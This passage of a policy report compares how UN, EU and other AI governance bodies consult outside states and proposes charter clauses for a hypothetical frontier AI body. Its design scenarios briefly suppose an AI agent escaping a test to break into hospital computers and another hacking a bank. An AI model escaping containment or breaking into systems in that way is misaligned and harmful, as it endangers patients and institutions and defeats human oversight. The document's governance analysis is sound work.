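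The report contains no policy recommendations. The General Assembly had asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", and Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs chose not to make any because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. This is a sensible way to protect scientific credibility among rival governments. The EU's statement in Geneva also stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline. But without recommendations, governments have nothing to accept or reject, so they can welcome the report and take no further action.

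Unlike Britain's Climate Change Committee, the UN panel has no legal targets to measure governments against, and no government or company has to respond to it.

The panel must present a report to the Dialogue every year, and its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The General Assembly held an informal briefing on the panel on 19 June 2026 (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, transcript, 2026). Governments may use these occasions to explain what they are doing about a risk the panel has identified, but they don't have to.

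The panel can still help small governments that lack their own experts. If such a government asks a capability-holder how it will control more capable agents, the capability-holder can't easily dismiss the concern as ignorant, because the panel's 40 experts, who come from every UN region, have raised it too. The panel also plans a brief on how effective different AI governance instruments are, which may help these governments decide what to ask for.

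### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

Unlike the UN arrangements, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has an executive with legal powers. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Act provides for three advisory bodies. The AI Board represents the member states, the Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, and the Advisory Forum represents a wider range of interests.

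The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, and an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set out the procedure:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.
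2. At least a simple majority of the panel decides to issue an alert.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, with its reasons, the relevant facts and a point of contact at the company that provides the model.
4. The Commission informs the AI Board, after which it "may" use its powers to assess the matter.
5. If the AI Office takes measures, it must inform the Board of them.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. But Article 90 does not require it to use any of these powers, answer the panel or decide by a certain date. An alert doesn't suspend the model's release either, so the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts.

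An alert is still much harder to ignore than a UN summary, because it concerns a particular model and goes to an institution with the power to act. If the Commission set an alert aside and the model then caused serious harm, officials would face pressure to explain why. This pressure depends partly on whether anyone outside the Commission learns of the alert. The AI Board could raise the matter if it knew, but Article 90 requires the Commission to inform the Board only before it uses its powers, not when it decides against using them.

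No alert has become public so far, which is unsurprising for such a new panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members and the members of the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026).

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until August 2026, when the Commission was due to gain its full investigative powers. The panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months, a gap like the earlier vacancy in the sanctions Ombudsperson's office.

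The Advisory Forum, established by Article 67, includes companies, civil society groups and academics. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes the forum's role as providing technical expertise and advice on a broad range of issues. The forum writes opinions and recommendations at the request of the Board or the Commission, and it must publish an annual report on its activities. Article 67 does not require the Commission to respond to the forum's opinions. The forum represents the people affected, but it has weaker rights than the narrower group of experts because it can't issue alerts.

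In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. This law postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, but the alert procedure is in a different part of the Act.

Governments outside the EU have no formal role in any of this, even though the results may affect them. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, said that binding global rules were essentially unachievable at present. He expected "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies to fill the gap, according to Stokel-Walker. A developing country might therefore benefit from a safety measure that the Commission obtains from an American company, even though nobody asked what the country's people needed.

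### Smaller circles

Several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI models. Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Kenya was the only African founder, and China was not a founder. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can share methods and test models together, but it does not decide which models companies may release.

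Access to unreleased models mostly depends on agreements between a company and one government. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Other countries depend on what the institute or the company chooses to share. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders can see little of how companies manage risks internally, beyond what the companies publish. They suggested deciding separately what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only institutions and evaluators.

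The US–China dialogue is smaller still. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two countries announced talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. An agreement between them on how to handle a dangerous model would probably matter more than anything the other 191 UN members said about it.

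Other governments are not part of the US–China talks, but they may still gain from them. In July, before the announcement, participants in the same off-the-record discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues. The risk for other governments is that the two countries settle a question between themselves and present it to the UN as already decided.

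Even friendly governments can be left out of such decisions. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, have been seeking reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. They became worried when the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

China has also founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. At least seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Togo and Tanzania, according to Fudan University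 (2026).

WAICO is a treaty-based intergovernmental body, so it could in principle give its smaller members firmer rights than the UN Dialogue does. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes a commitment to "extensive consultation". What this means in practice will depend on who controls the budget and staff, and whether China ever changes a plan because other members object. Some experts in the July discussion saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, and no Western country had joined.

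Companies often get closer to decision-makers than small states do. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the leaders. It also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions as partner countries. Such guests can be persuasive, but the next summit's chair doesn't have to invite them again.

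In July the ITU and its partners launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Togo and Singapore, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The commission can't make rules, and the American and Chinese governments are not on it. An open letter criticised the absence of civil society and academics. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who signed it, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

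Small states may find it more practical to seek influence through technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, and a Chinese state-backed institute is leading efforts to turn it into a system for testing them. The people who write the benchmarks influence what counts as safe. Drafters can also act on comments by changing the text before they adopt it. But a government needs experts who can follow the work, and China has organised for this better than most. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on security standards, lamented that Western executives no longer even know what the ITU is.

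### The four questions compared

None of the bodies in the table gives outsiders formal power to delay the release of a frontier model. The EU's alerts come closest to advice with consequences, because the institution that receives them can investigate and act.

| Body | Must anyone answer? | Can the people consulted delay a decision? | Must anyone report? | What happens by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
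| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | The co-chairs summarise the discussion | It probably ends after May 2027 unless the General Assembly renews it |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No | The panel reports every year, but governments need not report back | Its findings stand, but nobody has to act on them |
| EU Scientific Panel's alerts | Article 90 requires no reply | No | The AI Office must tell the AI Board about measures it takes | The model stays on the market |
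| EU Advisory Forum | Article 67 requires no reply | No | The forum reports every year on its own work | The Commission carries on as planned |
| Network of AI institutes | Not to outsiders | No | Not to outsiders | Members decide what to share |
| US–China dialogue | Not to outsiders | No | Not to outsiders | The two governments decide what others learn |
| WAICO | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

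## Designing consultation for a frontier AI body

Governments have begun to ask for an institution that does more than hold discussions. In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, asked UN members to explore one that could set standards for frontier AI, enable verification, and convene governments when a system crosses a defined capability threshold (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If governments create such a body, they will have to decide what the states outside its executive can do about its decisions.

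### A hypothetical body

The following body and its numbers are invented. A treaty gives it an executive of fifteen members and an assembly of 193 states. Ten of the executive's seats belong to capability-holders, and the assembly elects other states to the remaining five. The executive decides by simple majority, and the assembly can only advise.

Some of the ten could be companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how states might agree on rules built into AI chips, suggests that major multinational companies could have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for themselves.

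The executive faces three decisions:

- An emergency order. An AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into hospital computers in several countries, and the executive wants the developer to suspend the model everywhere.
- A testing standard. Developers would have to test new models for dangerous cyber skills before release. The assembly wants them to run the tests in twenty languages.
- A levy. The assembly wants frontier developers to pay 1% of their revenue into a fund for incident-response teams in poor countries and compensation for victims abroad.

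The levy responds to real concerns. High-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six, according to a UN envoy cited in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed when asked in Bridgetown that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

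### How many seats make a threshold empty

A rejection threshold does not help the assembly if the capability-holders can reach it on their own. The table assumes that the charter sets this threshold as a share of all fifteen seats, even when some members are absent.

| Votes needed to reject advice | Capability-holder seats that make the threshold empty | Members who can save the advice | Elected members that ten united capability-holders would need |
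|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 8 | 8 | None |
| 9 (60%) | 9 | 7 | None |
| 10 (two thirds) | 10 | 6 | None |
| 12 (three quarters) | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 (reverse consensus) | 15 | 1 | 5 |

If the capability-holders agreed with each other, neither ICANN's 60% threshold nor a two-thirds threshold would therefore have any effect in this body. A three-quarters threshold would have some effect, but only until the capability-holders gained two more seats.

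They may well disagree. Suppose six of the ten usually side with the United States and four with China. Under a three-quarters threshold, the American group and all five elected members have eleven of the fifteen votes, one short of what they need to reject advice that the Chinese group supports. A high threshold therefore lets each rival save advice it likes. Small states benefit when one of the rivals agrees with them.

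The charter could instead specify whose votes are needed to reject advice, for instance ten votes that include at least two of the five elected members. This would still work if the number of capability-holder seats changed. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a related rule for some of its decisions. If consensus fails, adoption requires two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. The parties normally reach consensus, so the rule has rarely been tested. In the AI body, a capability-holder might also win over two elected members by offering aid or access to its models.

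Decision thresholds deserve as much attention as seats, which negotiators tend to fight over hardest. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) makes this argument about the International Monetary Fund, whose Board of Governors usually decides by 50% of the weighted vote but needs 85% for some important issues. The United States holds a little over 16%, so it can block those decisions alone.

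### What a delay costs when AI moves quickly

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a 60-day hold would last half a doubling period. A one-year delay, slightly shorter than the House of Lords can impose, would last three, and by its end models could complete tasks eight times as long as those the executive had in mind when it made its decision.

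The estimate depends on which trend is used. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's figures, in which this length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023.

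Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure covers one company and uses an index of benchmark scores, so it does not convert directly into a doubling time for task length. The first row of the table shows what would happen if growth in task length sped up by the same factor from the 131-day trend.

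| Doubling time | Growth in task length during a 60-day hold | Growth during a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 69 days (131 ÷ 1.9) | 1.8 times | About 39 times |
| Four months | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 196 days | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |

There are good reasons to doubt all three rows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's chart after reanalysing the 228 tasks behind it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than benchmarks, and that OpenAI's internal data on real tasks showed far slower growth from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but could not determine a precise rate. Being able to complete longer tasks also does not make a model proportionally more dangerous.

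The uncertainty matters less for the design of a hold than one might expect. A sixty-day hold is tolerable for most standards in every row, because a standard that takes ten months to draft has to remain useful through several doublings anyway. A year-long hold is hard to defend in any row except perhaps the last.

### The emergency order: act first, review later

The assembly should have no power to delay the emergency order. If each day of delay costs the executive 20 units in the earlier cost model, an assembly that could hold the order for a week would have 140 units of leverage. It could demand almost anything while the agent was still inside the hospitals' computers.

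But an order that takes effect immediately can do a lot of damage. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it.

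For the hypothetical body, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. The executive issues the order by eight votes, and it takes effect at once.
2. Within 72 hours, the executive sends the assembly its reasons and gives the evidence to reviewers with security clearance.
3. By day 10, the assembly debates the order and may recommend ending, narrowing or extending it.
4. By day 25, the executive answers the assembly's main points in writing.
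5. On day 30, the order expires unless ten members, including two elected ones, vote to renew it.

An expiry date makes the executive give reasons for extending an order while people can still remember the incident and check the evidence. Otherwise, the executive can keep the order in force by saying nothing, and critics must find the votes to end it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains a similar idea. It would let a technical body make some changes quickly, but the changes would stay in effect only if an Executive Council approved them, and any Council member could veto them. A capability-holder on the Council could therefore end a measure against its own company. The hypothetical charter could reduce this danger by excluding such a member from the renewal vote and lowering the number of votes required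 accordingly.

Automatic expiry is too risky for an order that stops a developer from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because publication cannot be undone. For these orders, the charter should require the executive to vote by day 30 but keep the order in force until it does. The capability-holders could still delay the vote, so the assembly should at least be able to force a debate every month.

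### The testing standard: a short hold

The executive can publish its draft standard, wait for comments and answer them before it votes. If the vote goes against the assembly's request, the assembly may impose one 60-day hold.

With the figures from the earlier cost model, the executive would lose 5 units by refusing (4 from the hold and 1 from the explanation) and 10 by granting all twenty languages, so it would still refuse. It would grant five languages if doing so lost it only 4 units. The assembly can therefore win a modest change with a short hold alone, and it would do well to decide in advance which languages matter most.

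The 60-day hold doesn't have to postpone the new tests. Developers usually need time to prepare for a standard, and if the charter gave them three months, the hold could run within that period. The old standard could also stay in force until the new one replaced it. However, the executive would then lose less by waiting, so the assembly would have less leverage. That loss of leverage is acceptable where the delay would otherwise leave dangerous models untested.

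A hold can also give states time to produce evidence that the English tests miss dangerous answers in other languages. According to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026), Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that countries were beginning to close gaps in their capacity to evaluate models across languages and cultures. Many are still far from closing them. Noroeste quotes him as saying that 111 of the countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

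### The levy: delay has no force

A hold costs nothing to the capability-holders who would have to pay the levy, and it may save them money. They can also avoid the rejection threshold by leaving the proposal pending.

The charter could require the executive to accept, amend or reject any recommendation within 90 days, with written reasons. This would at least force the capability-holders to refuse openly. Ten of them voting together could still reject the levy under a two-thirds threshold, while under the alternative rule they would also need the votes of two elected members. Even if they failed to get those votes, the levy would not come into force, because somebody would still have to set the rate, collect the money and decide who receives it.

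Reverse consensus could solve this for a fully drafted levy, but capability-holders would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that let the assembly tax them unless all fifteen members objected. Annual reporting becomes more useful once the executive has agreed to a levy, because anyone can compare the money promised with the money paid.

The best time to obtain a levy is before the body exists, when capability-holders may want other governments' signatures and those governments can ask for a fixed contribution in return. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency with a dual mandate to promote research, access and benefit-sharing, and to develop safeguards and monitor compliance. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for AI capacity, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace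 safeguards* (2026). States that leave such terms for later will get little help from the consultation rules.

| Rule | Emergency order | Testing standard | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | By day 25, after the order takes effect | Before the vote | Exposes a refusal but does not prevent it |
| Rejection threshold | Apply it to renewal | Useful if ten capability-holders can't meet it alone | The executive can leave the proposal pending |
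| Reverse consensus | Possible for advice to lift a reversible restriction | Possible for narrow corrections | Capability-holders would probably refuse to sign |
| Hold before the decision | Too dangerous | One hold of 60 days | Gives the assembly no leverage |
| Report and debate | By day 10, then monthly while the order lasts | Yearly results of the tests | Yearly comparison of payments with promises |

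### Would capability-holders join?

The rules would achieve little if the states and companies that matter did not take part. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the 22 listed signatories of September's call. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) describes a similar pattern in talks on autonomous weapons, where states tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they became more able to deploy such weapons. He also argues that many of the most important decisions about frontier AI are made by a few private companies, which a treaty among states would not automatically cover.

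Researchers who design AI institutions worry about this too. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warns that countries may stay away if formal rules constrain them too much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that major states would insist on a veto over new rules, since others could otherwise combine against them.

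A state can also join and then leave. The United States withdrew from the 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax when Donald Trump returned to the White House, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

One way to make membership worth having is to tie it to chip imports. Belfield suggests that only countries whose regulation meets the agency's requirements should be able to import the most advanced AI chips. This could persuade a government that depends on imports to join, but it would do much less to persuade the United States, which has its own controls over chip exports and would have to enforce the scheme. China may prefer to build its own chips.

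Conditions on market access could put more pressure on American companies. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. According to dpa-AFX, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The threat of exclusion would be credible only if a large group of countries stuck to it, even when their own firms wanted the newest models.

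The other reply is to ask only for a written answer, an annual report and a 60-day hold, which leave every final decision with the executive. Capability-holders might accept these in return for standards that other countries recognise, which would spare companies from repeating tests in each market. But this reply does not cover the levy or broad reverse consensus, and the objection probably succeeds against those.

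### Can secret evidence be shared?

Frontier companies already argue that some evidence is too sensitive to publish. METR's November report drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

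McCandlish's argument about publication is reasonable, but it does not show that the evidence must stay inside the company. METR saw the data, reached its own conclusion and told the public how uncertain it was. An AI body could let cleared reviewers do the same for the assembly.

Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, draws a comparison with the IAEA, whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities and so give assurance to countries that could never build an inspection system themselves. Britain and the United States already test frontier models, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same safety assurance.

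A nuclear inspector can often compare the material in a building with the amount on record. AI evaluations leave more room for judgement, and both METR and Anthropic staff had doubts about how to interpret the data. The assembly should therefore choose several reviewers from different regions and let them publish disagreements. The charter should give someone other than the company the final decision on redactions and require the reviewers to state whether the missing evidence could change their conclusion.

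### Would blocs use delay to bargain over something else?

A coalition that opposes American export controls could hold up the testing standard until Washington relaxed them, whatever it thought of the standard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a coalition could similarly use votes on chip rules to slow down one state's chips or models, either over a political disagreement or to force that state to share its technology.

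Requiring a majority of the assembly would stop a handful of states from doing this, but not a large bloc. The Group of 77 has roughly 130 members, so it could start a hold alone if the rule required a majority of the 193 states (97 votes). It could perhaps do so even under a two-thirds rule (129 votes) if nearly all its members voted together.

The short limit is a better safeguard. In the example, a coalition with one 60-day hold can impose only 4 units of delay, which will not be enough to win a change in export policy. The charter should also require the coalition to name the change it wants in the standard, to guard against unrelated demands.

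*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) includes a model charter for a university committee that can veto research. Committee members, faculty and outside community representatives can all start the process, but a veto requires five of eight votes and written reasons. An AI assembly could similarly let any ten states propose a hold but require 97 votes to impose it. A small country with a real problem would then get a hearing without being able to stop the executive alone.

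Some linkage may even be desirable. Small states may have only their cooperation on a standard to offer in return for the levy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also acknowledges that a supermajority's power over an individual state could help counter the concentration of power. A 60-day limit allows some of this bargaining while limiting the harm it can do.

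### Is a voice without a vote still tokenism?

Leaders of small states usually begin with a more basic complaint. Mottley said in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to contribute their perspective to the rules that affect them. Guterres said that the most exposed countries should have a voice in making decisions instead of just adapting to them. Neither was demanding a vote, but a voice the executive can ignore would hardly satisfy either of them.

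Some designs would not even give every country a hearing on the most important decisions. Velasco and colleagues propose that AI summits have one track on governing advanced AI, for a core group of countries and leading companies, and another on using AI in the public interest, for a wider group. Their list of potential core members includes China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no country in Africa or Latin America. They want the summits to consider the Global South's needs, and they argue, fairly, that a small group can agree more easily. But the wider group's track would not cover the governance of advanced AI.

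The draft superintelligence treaty would let its Executive Council hold deliberative sessions with "selected additional Parties". A government that could speak only when the Council selected it would have even less protection than the residents in Arnstein's cases.

Under Arnstein's broader definition, all the rules in this hypothetical body would be tokenism, because the executive keeps the right to decide. That seems too harsh for the testing standard, since the assembly can identify a fault, make the executive answer it, and win a change the executive would not otherwise have made. Arnstein is largely right about the levy. A united group that benefits from doing nothing can listen for years without acting, and better procedure will not change what it wants. States that care most about sharing benefits should seek a vote on it, or put the amount in the treaty, even if they have to accept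 weaker rights elsewhere.

### Rules that reinforce each other, and how to evade them

An executive can get round almost any of these rules if the rule stands alone. Some combinations make this harder.

Combining reasons with independent review is probably the most useful. Suppose reviewers show that the English tests miss dangerous answers in Swahili. The executive can no longer write that the tests are adequate, so the burden of explaining a refusal might rise from 1 unit to 7. Adding 4 units for the hold brings the burden of refusing to 11, compared with 10 for granting all twenty languages. The executive therefore grants them, although neither the review nor the hold would have been enough alone.

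| Combination | How the rules help each other | Likely evasion | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and independent review | The reviewers can check whether the reasons are true | Leave reviewers' posts vacant, or restrict what they see | Reviewers stay until successors arrive, and report any refusal of access |
| Report and deadline | The criticism arrives while someone can still act on it | Send a list of meetings with no analysis | Fix the questions the report must answer |
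| Rejection threshold and compulsory vote | The executive can't leave advice pending | Claim that the plan already follows the advice | Let the assembly's committee dispute this and require a vote |
| Expiry and a higher threshold for renewal | Continuing needs more support than starting did | Let the order lapse, then issue it again | Treat an order with the same effect as a renewal |
| Hold and early publication | States can use the time to study the real draft | Make large changes after the hold ends | Allow a new hold if the changes go beyond what the assembly requested |

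ICANN's board, the Security Council and American agencies have used several of these evasions. Others are predictions, including that this body would reissue an emergency order. An executive could also avoid the hold by calling an ordinary standard an emergency order. The 30-day expiry limits what the executive would gain, provided the charter counts a reissued order as a renewal.

If every decision required an answer, a review, a hold and a debate, the executive would move its real work to informal meetings among the capability-holders. The full procedure should therefore apply only to binding standards, long-lasting emergency orders and rules about money. Routine technical updates could take effect after a short notice period unless several states objected.

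### Clauses for a charter, in order of priority

The ranking reflects how much each clause would probably help the consulted states, how likely capability-holders are to accept it, and how good the evidence is. No frontier AI body has used any of these clauses, so every rating requires judging how far experience elsewhere applies.

| Rank | Clause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The executive may not adopt a standard until it has published the draft and main evidence for 30 days and answered significant objections. A vote that breaks this rule is invalid. | Moderate. American courts have enforced a similar duty, and comments do change rules, but mostly for business. An AI body might have no court. |
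| 2 | The assembly may hold a standard once, for 60 days, by majority vote. It must state the change it wants. | Moderate. The European Parliament gained influence from delay across 925 proposals, but it also had other powers to bargain with. |
| 3 | Independent reviewers see confidential evidence and publish their findings. The executive must reply by a fixed date. | Moderate for making evasion harder, weak for changing decisions. Britain's climate committee has clear legal targets that an AI body may lack. |
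| 4 | Emergency orders take effect at once and expire after 30 days unless the executive renews them. Orders that prevent irreversible acts continue until a vote. | Weak. American interim rules show the danger of leaving out expiry, but do not test this remedy. |
| 5 | The executive must vote on the assembly's recommendations within 90 days. Rejection takes ten votes, including two elected members. | Weak for the special majority. ICANN's experience suggests that compulsory negotiation matters more than the threshold. |
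| 6 | The regular budget pays for delegates and shared technical advisers from poor countries. | Good evidence of unequal delegations, weak evidence that funding alone brings influence. |
| 7 | Advice to remove a company or country from a restricted list takes effect after 60 days unless the whole executive rejects it. | Strong record in one setting, the UN sanctions list, but little evidence from elsewhere. |
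| 8 | The assembly debates every rejection of its advice within ten working days. | Strong evidence that automatic debates take place, and very weak evidence that they change decisions. |

The seventh clause ranks low despite the Ombudsperson's record because it would cover few decisions and capability-holders would resist extending it. The debate comes last because it is the easiest clause to obtain and requires the least of the executive. Negotiators should be careful about accepting it as a substitute for the first two clauses. The levy is not in the list because its rate and payment dates belong among the treaty's financial terms, where the executive could not change them on its own.
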